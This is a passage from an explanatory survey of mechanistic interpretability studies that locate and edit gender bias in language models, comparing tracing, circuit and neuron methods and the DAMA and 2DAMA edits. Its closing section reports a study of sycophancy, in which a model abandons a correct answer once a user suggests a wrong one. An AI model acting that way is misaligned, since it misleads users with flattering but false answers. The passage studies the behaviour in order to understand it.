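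The likely reason is that tracing and editing do different things. Tracing finds the activations that carry information the model already has. An edit only has to add something to the residual stream that outweighs this information, and it may be able to do so from a layer that contributed little to the original answer. The same could be true for gender. Retraining the last four attention layers might have worked on Winobias because those layers can override a stereotype, wherever it comes from. But Hase and colleagues studied facts, used noise and edited MLPs, so their result may not apply to heads found with matched prompts.

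A successful edit is also weak evidence that the location was right. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* adapts methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location, and describes a case in which such edits seem to confirm a location that is clearly wrong. A control such as the ten random heads is therefore essential, because it shows whether the same treatment would have worked elsewhere.

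Wu and Barez provide some evidence that a good circuit does help with editing. They selected 50 of 986 Professions-style prompts for which GPT-2 small gave the stereotyped pronoun a probability more than 50 percentage points higher than the other pronoun. For each prompt, they found ten circuits, one from the original wording and nine from paraphrases. They kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit scored above 0.8 on their own faithfulness measure.

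They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of them interpretable. They set the gender-related features in a circuit to zero and measured how far the bias fell. The bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits with the most faithful circuit for each prompt and 0.23 with the least faithful. The most faithful circuits also reduced bias more per feature removed, so their advantage did not come only from containing more gender features.

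The practical effect was modest. The average gap between the two pronouns was 54 percentage points. Removing the features in the best circuits reduced it by about 6 points, and removing those in the worst reduced it by about 1. More faithful circuits identified better features to remove.

Together, these results suggest treating a location in the model as a candidate for intervention that a developer has to compare with other locations of the same size. A location can also be useful without editing, for example to check whether the model uses the same mechanism for two sentences. Both uses are easier if the location stays the same when the wording or the model changes slightly.

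### Stability across wording and training

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, tested this in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. They credit Chintam's group with reducing stereotypes substantially with minimal loss of performance, which is more than the results above support. They used EAP to rank edges for gender bias and nationality bias.

The gender prompts were "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", with 320 professions in the "doctor" slot. The counterfactual prompts replaced the profession with "broadcaster", because the models' predictions after that word were the most gender-neutral. Using "man" or "woman" instead would have introduced a factual gender. For nationality, the prompts were "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", and the neutral replacement was "Emirati".

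The top edges for the two gender wordings overlapped substantially, while those for the two nationality wordings had little in common. Gender and nationality shared hardly any edges. Gender therefore looks more stable, but the two gender sentences have almost the same structure and differ in only a few words, so the overlap doesn't show that the same edges would matter in a sentence with a different structure.

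Chandna and colleagues also trained the models further, either on text that favoured all nationalities or on Shakespeare. The top edges changed noticeably in both cases, even though Shakespeare has nothing to do with the bias. They report this comparison only for nationality prompts, so it is unclear whether gender edges change in the same way.

Their measure makes the rankings harder to interpret. They considered using either the probability of male words minus that of female words among the ten most likely next words, or the probability of male words alone. They chose the second because a circuit made of the top edges came closer to the full model on it. But as with the single probability in causal tracing, an edge can score highly on this measure even if it raises the probabilities of "him" and "her" equally.

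Patching the top edges reduced gender bias by 20 to 22% in GPT-2 small and 25 to 29% in Llama-2, but by only 1 to 3% in GPT-2 large. It also made the models worse at other tasks. In GPT-2 large, scores on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, fell by 6 to 10%, several times as much as the bias did. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the edges involved in bias also serve general language abilities. They call the bias highly localised because ablating the top 40% of edges removed over 90% of the bias score in GPT-2 small and Llama-2. However, they compared the ablated models with the intact ones, and removing any 40% of a model's edges might lower the score by a similar amount.

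Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, added the missing control in a study of a different bias. Language models tend to continue sentences about "us" with more positive words than sentences about "them". The group ranked edges for this tendency with EAP in four models, patched the top 1%, and compared the result with patching equally many random edges:

| Model | Fall in bias score, top-ranked edges | Fall in bias score, random edges |
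|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The ranking is informative, since the top edges had two to four times the effect of random ones. Both kinds of patching also damaged the models' general abilities, especially their prediction of ordinary text. Prama and colleagues therefore say that the lower bias scores cannot count as selective debiasing and may partly come from disrupting the models' predictions as a whole.

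Their evidence that the bias is concentrated in few edges is weaker. They describe circuits of 30 edges as recovering a substantial part of the bias. In GPT-2 large, however, the circuit's score for positivity towards "us" differed from the full model's score of 0.250 by 0.214, or 86%. Across the four models and both halves of the bias, this gap was 61 to 86% on their preferred measure. The estimated scores also overstate the concentration. In Llama-2, the top 1% of edges accounted for around 70% of the EAP score for positivity towards "us", but patching them lowered the measured bias by only 26.4%.

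To create the counterfactual in most experiments, the group replaced the identity in the sentence, such as a political or religious label, with a placeholder like "abc" and left "we" or "they" in place. The edges they found may therefore carry information about identities rather than the distinction between "us" and "them".

To test stability, Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after further training. For positivity towards "us", training on Shakespeare preserved 92% of the edges in GPT-2 small but only 2% in Llama-2. Training designed to reduce the bias preserved 98% in GPT-2 small and none in Llama-3. So the edges a developer identifies in one version of a large model may be the wrong ones in the next, even if nobody tried to change the bias in between.

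### Bias in response to the user's phrasing

All the studies so far concern how a model completes a sentence about someone, but a model can also treat its users differently. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", while the other was more direct. Both versions asked for the same document, but the four models tested tended to answer the less direct version in plainer language, most clearly for emails and job applications.

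To see where this difference arises, Van Koevering and Field patched each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with activations from the other version of the request and measured the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions. The divergence was highest in layers 0 to 7, at about 6.4 to 6.6, which they take as a sign that the early layers matter most.

This localises the effect only weakly, since the divergence was still 5.4 at layer 22, more than four-fifths of the maximum. Patching a whole early layer is also close to changing the request itself, so a large effect there is expected, as with the embeddings in the 2020 study. And the KL divergence reflects any change in the next word, including changes unrelated to how plain or formal the answer is.

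Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name, which had virtually no effect on the answers. A linear probe could still recover the gender of the name from the activations with up to 72% accuracy, and the style of the request with up to 99%. A test that only swapped names would not have detected the difference in treatment.

They also tried to control the style directly by adding a vector to the activations at layer 5. The output changed as intended, but it stayed coherent only when the vector's strength was within a narrow range. They infer that the model's representation of style is entangled with features it needs to write coherent text.

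### One model, five locations

Five of these studies include GPT-2 small, and each points to a somewhat different part of it:

| Study | Prompts | What the researchers ranked or traced | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | a pronoun that could refer to either of two people | attention weights at the pronoun | layers 4 and 5 |
| Chintam and colleagues | a profession, then a pronoun to predict | head outputs at the last token | mostly layers 8 to 11 |
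| Mathwin and colleagues | a name, then a pronoun to predict | edges at several tokens | heads in layers 0, 4, 6, 9 and 10 |
| Chandna and colleagues | a profession and a mistake or miracle | edges | layers 2 to 6 |
| Prama and colleagues | "us" or "them" with an identity | edges | peak at layers 8 and 9 |

The weights are the same in every row, so the disagreement must come from the prompts, the measures and the parts the researchers chose to examine. Chandna's and Prama's groups disagree even though they used the same search method. They also disagree on Llama-2, where Chandna's group found its edges mainly in layers 0 to 11 and the last two layers, while Prama's group found them mostly in layers 16 to 23. The location of gender bias in GPT-2 small is therefore well defined only for a given task, counterfactual and measure.

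Across these studies, components that a search ranks highly usually affect the measured bias more than random ones do. The main exception is Winobias in the study by Chintam and colleagues. Changing the highly ranked components also tends to harm the model's other abilities, which suggests that they also serve other functions.

Some of that overlap may come from the prompts. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues still included the contrast between an occupation and "man" or "woman" among their test tasks, arguing that it isolates what the occupation contributes to the pronoun. But the swap also introduces the factual gender of "man", so a developer who disabled the top-ranked heads could damage the model's knowledge of English without changing its stereotype about nurses.

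## Separating stereotypes from factual knowledge of gender

A language model should predict "she" after "The sister said that", because the gender of "sister" is factual. Preferring "she" after "The nurse said that" reflects a stereotype. Context can also establish gender, so if an earlier sentence refers to the nurse as "he", the model should keep using "he". A good debiasing method would therefore change the prediction only where the text does not establish the gender.

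The 2020 experiments could not show whether changing the highly ranked components would remove stereotypes while preserving factual knowledge of gender, because the counterfactual prompt used "man", a word with a factual gender. A highly ranked neuron may carry the stereotype about nurses, or it may carry gender in general, in which case the model also relies on it for words like "sister".

### Prompts that would tell the two apart

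Two other pairs of prompts would help. "The sister said that" and "The brother said that" differ in factual gender. "The nurse said that" and "The carpenter said that" differ in stereotypical gender, and neither word has a factual one. An experimenter could patch the same component in both pairs:

| Changes the pronoun between "sister" and "brother" | Changes the pronoun between "nurse" and "carpenter" | What the component probably carries |
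|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | gender in general |
| yes | no | factual gender |
| no | yes | stereotypes about occupations |

Nurses and carpenters differ in more than their gender stereotypes, so the experimenter would have to average over many pairs of occupations. A simpler check for anyone who plans to disable a component is to disable it and see whether the model still continues "The sister said that" with "she".

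### Mediation analysis of debiased models

The total effect is ambiguous in the same way, which matters when researchers use it to judge whether debiasing has worked. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) repeated the 2020 measurements on two versions of GPT-2 small that they had debiased by further training. They trained one on text with gendered words swapped, such as "her" for "his", and the other with increased dropout to weaken associations between words. The total effect of replacing an occupation with "man" or "woman" fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with the swapped text and to 1.86 with dropout.

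The total effect falls if a model loses its stereotypes or if it loses the knowledge that "man" goes with "he". Loss of knowledge is the more likely explanation for another of their results. When they trained the original GPT-2 to detect toxic comments, its total effect dropped to 0.12, and they suggest that such training may reduce bias. However, in an unbiased model the ratio of "he" to "she" after an occupation is 1, so a total effect of 0.12 would put the ratio after "man" at only 1.12, and the model would barely prefer "he" to "she" for a man. Vig and colleagues had measured the same total effect, 0.12, in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. The training had probably damaged the model's use of pronouns in general, and reporting the two ratios separately would have shown this.

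The averages also need some caution because the unmodified model's overall effect (2.87) is lower than its effects for male professions (4.0) and female professions (30.2), and an overall average should normally lie between the two.

Jeoung and Diesner found the largest changes among influential neurons in the first two layers, including the embedding, and recommended that future work focus there. This is weak evidence of where the bias is located, because replacing neurons at the changed word favours the embedding by design. The most influential attention heads were in layer 0 of the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped text, and in layer 10 after training on toxic comments. A list of influential heads made before debiasing may therefore be out of date afterwards.

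Results on other bias tests conflicted with the total effect. Dropout lowered the total effect most but raised the share of stereotyped choices on CrowS-Pairs from 56.9% to 57.6%. The swapped text lowered that share to 55.0% but raised the effect size on one SEAT test from −0.02 to 0.86. SEAT tests measure how closely a model associates men's and women's names with topics such as career and family.

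### Shared circuits in GKnow

In May 2026, Veloso and Schütze released GKnow, a dataset for comparing stereotypes and factual gender directly. Each prompt contains a word from which the model can infer a gender, and has an expected next word that fits this gender. Both words come from five categories: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "female", names, words with factual gender, and words with stereotypical gender. Pairing each category with the other four gives 20 kinds of prompt, such as these:

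| Prompt | Expected next word | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The sister is nice, isn't | she | factual |
| The nurse is nice, isn't | she | stereotypical |
| Mary identifies as | female | factual |
| The nurse identifies as | female | stereotypical |
| She is a | nurse | stereotypical |

A prompt counts as stereotypical if either word is stereotypical. Names count as factual, although Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be wrong. The stereotypical words are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" and "assertive". The experiments use 6,992 of the full dataset's 91,490 prompts.

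Veloso and Schütze searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B with EAP-IG, the edge-scoring method described earlier. They concentrated on prompts that ask for a pronoun or an explicit gender word, because the models gave the expected word a probability below 0.3% on other prompts. For each kind of prompt, they added 10,000 edges at a time, less than 1% of the model's total, until the circuit reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

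They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits. If two circuits of 10,000 edges each shared 5,000, the overlap would be 5,000 / 15,000, or 33%. They found a high overlap between the circuits for stereotypes and those for factual gender.

They also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance on one kind of prompt can be recovered with a circuit found on another kind. In Llama, the circuit for prompts like "The nurse identifies as" recovered all of the model's performance on prompts like "She identifies as". Circuits found with words like "sister" also worked well on the matching stereotype prompts. Circuits for predicting explicit gender words did somewhat better when the answer was again a gender word, recovering 77.2% of the performance on average, than when it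 was a pronoun, where they recovered 72.9%.

This is good evidence that the models use much of the same machinery for both, but the design may exaggerate the overlap. The counterfactual prompts replace both "nurse" and "sister" with "male", so both searches trace the contrast with a word that has a factual gender. The 2020 design had the same problem. Contrasting "nurse" with "carpenter" instead might give a more distinct circuit. The comparison also includes only gender tasks, so the models may need some of the shared edges for any short English prompt.

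### Disabling neurons

Veloso and Schütze then tested whether disabling neurons, the entries in the longer vector inside an MLP, would remove the stereotypes. To rank the neurons, they raised each one from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, averaged the gradient of the expected answer's probability over the steps, and multiplied the average by the neuron's normal value. They used prompts like "The nurse identifies as" for the ranking because a developer who wanted to remove bias would look for neurons there. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero.

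The table gives the results for Llama. The percentages compare only three candidate answers: the expected word, its counterpart for the opposite gender, and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Neurons disabled | Stereotype prompts: expected / opposite / neutral | Factual prompts: expected / opposite / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% / 28.9% / 3.4% | 91.5% / 7.2% / 1.3% |
| 10 | 63.6% / 26.4% / 10.0% | 90.1% / 7.9% / 2.0% |
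| 50 | 47.0% / 23.8% / 29.2% | 79.9% / 12.4% / 7.8% |

Disabling 50 neurons lowered the probability of the expected answer by 20.6 percentage points on stereotype prompts and 11.6 on factual ones, so by this measure the intervention seems partly successful. On the stereotype prompts, however, the neutral word gained all the probability that the expected word lost, and the opposite gender also became less likely, so the ratio of the expected to the opposite gender fell only from 2.3 to 2.0. On factual prompts, this ratio halved, from 12.8 to 6.5. These figures are rough because they are ratios of averages, but by this measure, which is similar to the one in the 2020 study, the intervention damaged factual gender more than stereotypes. On about a tenth of the factual prompts, the expected answer was no longer the most likely of the three.

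Disabling 50 random neurons had no measurable effect, so the damage depends on which neurons are disabled. Veloso and Schütze also disabled 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotype prompts, and the expected answer's share on those prompts rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%. Most of the neurons that influence the stereotype therefore also matter for factual gender.

Setting neurons to their average value instead of zero had a milder effect in Llama, where changing 50 neurons lowered the score for the expected answer to 61.5% on stereotype prompts and 88.2% on factual ones. But in Olmo, this method lowered the factual score from 90.1% to 57.5%, a much larger drop than on stereotype prompts, where the score fell from 63.7% to 49.8%.

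### Damage that bias benchmarks miss

On a benchmark with only stereotype prompts, the drop from 67.7% to 47.0% would count as progress. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after every prompt would even get a perfect score, although it would no longer favor "she" for a sister or "he" for a brother.

StereoSet, a common bias benchmark, offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless completion for each sentence. With 50 neurons disabled in Llama, the stereotypical completion's share fell from 65.3% to 62.6% and the anti-stereotypical one's rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. The changes were not statistically significant, but they were in the direction a developer would want.

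Veloso and Schütze also used DiFair, which separates sentences that specify a gender from those that don't. Disabling ten neurons narrowed the gap between masculine and feminine words by only 0.6 points where the sentence did not specify a gender, which was not significant. Where the sentence did specify a gender, the gap narrowed by 5.3 points, a significant but undesirable change.

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, had reported more encouraging results from editing neurons. They compared two prompts in Llama-7B, where "woman" is more likely than "man" after "The nurse is a" but less likely after "The guard is a". They identified "gender neurons" whose values change sign with the occupation. One, in attention head 7 of layer 18, has the value −0.41 for the nurse and 0.38 for the guard. A positive value makes words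 such as "himself" and "gentleman" more likely, and a negative value favours "herself" and "actress". All of these words have factual gender, so the neuron may well be involved in both stereotypes and factual gender, as GKnow would suggest.

Two of the ten neurons ranked most important for gender bias were "general neurons" in an early layer, which respond to the marker at the start of the text. Setting both to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic.

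Yu and Ananiadou therefore filtered their candidates. They excluded neurons that act mainly at the start marker, disabled the others one at a time, and chose 50 by their effects on both bias and arithmetic. The table compares this with an unfiltered ranking of 50 neurons and with fine-tuning on reversed stereotypes such as "The nurse is a man":

| Change to Llama-7B | StereoSet (higher is better) | WinoGender (lower is better) | Reading | Arithmetic |
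|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Filtered neurons | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Unfiltered neurons | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The edited model with the best StereoSet score lost most of its ability to do arithmetic. Filtering the edit avoided that damage but reduced bias only slightly. Yu and Ananiadou tested four general abilities but not factual knowledge of gender, so the filtered edit could have harmed that knowledge without their noticing.

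### Gender-neutral neurons

Most of this work treats gender as binary. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For its larger dataset, GPT-4o wrote 8,600 sentences for each category, each with one term such as "actress" or a neutral job title and at least one matching pronoun. The paper assigns a neuron to a category if it is clearly more active for that category's sentences than for the other two kinds. On this dataset, most of the neurons were in the first three layers.

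They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender with the neurons for the other two categories disabled. The effect on word counts was small. With a feminine target, the share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama. With a neutral target, the share of neutral words rose by 0.22 points in Qwen but fell by 0.31 in Llama, and on a smaller dataset it hardly changed in either model. The benefit was clearer in human judgments. Two annotators found the intended gender in 99% and 94% of the rewritten sentences, compared with 85% and 87% without the intervention.

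You et al. acknowledge that some of the selected neurons, especially the neutral ones, may not be specific to gender. Because explicitly gendered words such as "actress" and "she" define the categories, the results mainly concern factual gender. They do not show whether the same neurons respond to stereotyped words such as "nurse".

### Filtering out stereotypes

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) set out to remove stereotypes from the masked models BERT and ELECTRA while keeping factual gender. They used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring". When "she" is hidden, any influence of "nurse" on the predicted pronoun is a stereotype. When "nurse" is hidden instead, "she" provides factual gender that the model can use to predict the noun.

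A trained probe rotates a model's activations into new coordinates and gives each coordinate one weight for stereotypes and another for factual gender. Most weights end up close to zero, and the rest mark the coordinates that encode each signal. Stereotypes were encoded in 18 to 80 coordinates, depending on the model. A simple filter removes all of these stereotype coordinates, while a selective filter keeps the ones that have a larger weight for factual gender than for stereotypes.

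To test the filters, Limisiewicz and Mareček measured how much revealing a noun changes the logarithm of the ratio of "he" to "she". They squared the changes and averaged them, once over 104 gender-neutral nouns and once over 26 nouns with factual gender. Filtering the top layer of ELECTRA gave these results:

| Filter | Neutral nouns (should fall) | Nouns with factual gender (should stay) |
|---|---|---|
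| None | 0.367 | 1.360 |
| Simple | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| Selective | 0.186 | 0.901 |

The simple filter removed almost all of the factual signal. The selective filter kept two thirds of it but also left half of the stereotype. The selective filter separated the two better in the large version of BERT, where applying it to two layers left 20% of the stereotype and 55% of the factual signal. There may not have been much bias to remove from these models. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) repeated the bias measurement on the base version of BERT and judged the bias small after considering effect size.

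### The DAMA projection

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, went on to edit a model's weights with a method called DAMA. They applied it to LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and measured the two kinds of gender by fitting the equation

p(he) − p(she) = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

Here x_s and x_f are people's ratings of a word's stereotypical and factual gender, from −1 for female to 1 for male. The coefficient a_s measures how strongly the model follows stereotypes, and a_f measures how strongly it follows factual gender. An ideal edit would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged.

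To choose which layers to edit, they ran causal tracing on the MLPs, adding noise to the occupation, and fitted the same equation to the resulting probabilities. In the 7B model, gender had the clearest influence in layers 0 to 5 at the occupation and in layers 18 to 25 at the last token. They chose the later group because it seemed to carry less factual gender information, and edited layers 21 to 29.

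The experiments that varied the number of edited layers always started from the same layer, so they don't show that tracing found a better place to edit than another method would have. But tracing had suggested that the last layers counteract the bias, and editing the last two did make both the bias and the perplexity worse.

The edit to each layer has four steps:

1. Run the model on stereotype prompts and record the vector u that enters the MLP's output matrix W at the last token.
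2. For each prompt, use gradient descent to find the MLP outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they".
3. Use partial least squares, a statistical method, to find the directions in the actual outputs Wu that vary most closely with those target outputs. For the 7B model, DAMA keeps 256 directions out of 4,096.
4. Put these directions into the columns of a matrix B, calculate P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, and replace W with PW.

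Multiplying by P removes the part of the output that lies along the chosen directions. In an invented example, an MLP outputs three numbers, and the only gender direction is (1, 1, 0). If the output for "nurse" is (5, 1, 2), the part along this direction is (3, 3, 0), and the edited output is (2, −2, 2). If the output for "sister" is (7, 3, 1), the edit subtracts (5, 5, 0) and leaves (2, −2, 1). The projection applies to every input, so it removes the gender component from both words. Factual gender information remains only if it lies along other directions.

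Limisiewicz and colleagues left words with factual gender out of the training prompts in order to protect that knowledge. The results show how far this worked:

| Model | Stereotype coefficient, before and after | Factual coefficient, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 |
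| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 |

In the 7B model, DAMA removed the stereotype and 88% of the influence of factual gender. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%. In the larger models, the coefficients for stereotype and factual gender fell at nearly the same rate.

The edit also reduced bias in other tests. On WinoBias, the 7B model's accuracy had been 40.3 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and this gap shrank to 31.5 points. The edit reduced the 7B model's general ability only slightly, raising its perplexity from 26.1 to 28.9. It harmed the 65B model more, lowering its accuracy on easy science questions from 73.9% to 67.7%.

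Fine-tuning the same layers of the 7B model with LoRA separated stereotypes from factual knowledge of gender better. It lowered the stereotype coefficient to 0.144 and kept the factual one at 0.261, but nearly doubled the perplexity, to 51.1.

### Telling the algorithm what to keep

2DAMA, the successor to DAMA, also uses examples of factual gender. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, put 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" into the same sentences as 219 occupations. 2DAMA compares how strongly each direction in a layer's output varies with stereotypes and with factual gender. It keeps the directions in which factual gender dominates by a chosen margin and erases the other directions that carry stereotypes. It also replaces partial least squares with LEACE, which makes the smallest change needed to remove all linear correlation with a signal, so nobody has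 to set the number of directions in advance.

Limisiewicz and colleagues proved that erasing stereotypes this way leaves factual gender intact if the two signals lie in orthogonal directions and are independent given the layer's output. They consider the independence assumption unlikely to hold in a real model. In the 12 layers of Llama 2 13B that they edited, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread over hundreds. The algorithm erased 304 to 782 directions per layer and kept 12 to 22. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54 to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

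The effect on predictions was weaker, probably because attention heads and unedited layers still carry gender to the output. The table shows how much of each original coefficient was left after the edit:

| Model | DAMA: stereotype | DAMA: factual | 2DAMA: stereotype | 2DAMA: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% | 50% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 27% | 53% | 63% |

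2DAMA kept a larger share of factual gender than of the stereotype, by 5 to 15 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for DAMA. But it still left about half of the stereotype and removed more than a third of the factual influence.

Losing factual gender information does more harm in translation, because many languages mark gender on nouns and articles. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model, ALMA-R, and tested it on English sentences whose pronouns show a worker's gender. For Czech, DAMA with LEACE reduced the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 26.3 to 21.6 F1 points, but the gap between sentences about men and women grew from 2.1 to 17.7 points. Setting 2DAMA to preserve more factual gender information limited this second gap to 7.2 points, still more than three times the unedited model's gap. 2DAMA worked better for German, cutting the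 stereotype gap from 30.5 to 22.6 points and leaving the gap between men and women almost unchanged.

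## What fairness and safety research took from each other

Most of the debiasing methods described so far came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Activation patching also has roots there, but it became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, a separate community that many people joined because they worried about AI safety. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of both groups, which worked on similar problems with similar tools for several years but had little contact.

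### Two communities

NLP researchers began publishing focused analyses of neural networks' linguistic abilities around 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the field's main conference series added an interpretability track in 2020. The gender study belongs to this tradition, and its co-author Belinkov helped found the workshop.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from computer vision. Chris Olah first used it publicly in March 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. In 2021, after several of these researchers had moved to Anthropic, the series turned to language models. Many newcomers had no background in NLP. Some had none in machine learning either, and joined because they believed language models posed an existential risk that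 a deeper understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the work existed.

When the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as an example a popular 2022 guide by Nanda, which credited activation patching to the causal tracing paper rather than to Vig's and Geiger's groups. They write that the quarrel faded because the safety-minded community attracted students and millions of dollars from charities linked to effective altruism, which gave NLP researchers good reasons to call their own work "mechanistic". The word now often describes who did the research rather than the methods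 they used.

In later surveys, Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities came together under the new term, and *Unboxing the Black Box* says the clash led both sides to re-evaluate their methods. The latter also oversimplifies by calling AI safety the common goal of both. Saphra and Wiegreffe list curiosity, social responsibility and better tools as shared motives, but attribute concern about catastrophic risk only to many members of the mechanistic community.

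### What each side wanted from a location

Vig and colleagues started from counterfactual fairness, the principle that changing a sensitive attribute such as gender should not change a model's predictions. A few prompts containing the word "nurse" are enough to show that GPT-2 violates this principle, so finding the components responsible was useful mainly for repairing the model.

Safety researchers want to repair models too, but they also hope to detect behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues argue that safety training and adversarial testing may fail against more sophisticated problems, and that knowledge of a model's internals could help find and control them, though they say it isn't clear whether current methods can do this. A detector needs stronger evidence than a repair, because a developer can check a repair by measuring the bias again but may have no independent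 way to check a warning based on the model's internals.

AI safety and AI ethics, which includes fairness research, are also largely separate fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both, and that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The separation may be weaker than this figure suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The data also leave out preprints and forum posts, where much of the early mechanistic work appeared.

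Roytburg and Miller describe two objections that keep the fields apart. Critics of safety research say it diverts money and attention from people AI systems already harm. Critics of ethics research say demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The gender study largely avoided the second objection by reducing a social concern to a ratio of two probabilities, which engineers could use for other purposes.

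### Gender prompts as a test task

Researchers who develop circuit methods adopted most of the 2020 design: prompts that differ in one respect, a comparison of two answers, and a measured effect for each component. Many also reused the gender prompts. Hanna and colleagues made them one of six tasks for testing EAP-IG. *EAP-GP* (2025), which introduces another gradient-based method, uses pairs such as "The poet was promoted because" and "The man was promoted because" and measures the logit difference. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also used the task, as did Zhang and colleagues.

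Other papers changed the task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) applies Winobias to Llama-3-8B by adding a question about whom the pronoun refers to, and keeps only the examples that the model gets wrong because of its bias. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses sentences such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" and describes them as a test of societal associations between names and gender. Veloso and Schütze, by contrast, treat the gender of a name as factual.

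The prompts work well for testing circuit methods, since even GPT-2 small shows the bias, but the aim is now to find a small part of the network that reproduces it. The model prefers "she" after "nurse", so a circuit that gave both pronouns equal probability would count as a failure. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the method would help remove the bias.

### Patching a sycophantic answer

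Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, is a safety-relevant behaviour that fits the 2020 design fairly well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied factual multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

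Suppose the right answer is "(D) Helium". The plain prompt contains only the question and the choices. In the opinion prompt, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches from D to B. A third prompt contains no opinion but swaps the labels so that B is helium, the correct answer. This prompt is a control because the model's answer also changes from D to B, but without sycophancy. A pair such as "sister" and "brother" could serve as the same kind of control in a study of gender stereotypes.

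Chen and colleagues copied activations from the plain run into each of the other two runs. If Δ is the logit of the plain answer (D) minus the logit of the changed answer (B), then

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ unpatched) / (Δ plain − Δ unpatched)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the logit difference of the plain run. The added opinion makes one prompt longer than the other, so their activations no longer match up token by token. The researchers therefore patched only at the last token, which both prompts share.

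When the residual stream was patched in the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. In the opinion run, it began to rise around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Patching single heads gave similar results. In the later layers, a head's effects in the two runs were strongly correlated (r = 0.85), as one would expect of heads that retrieve answers in general. In the earlier layers, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

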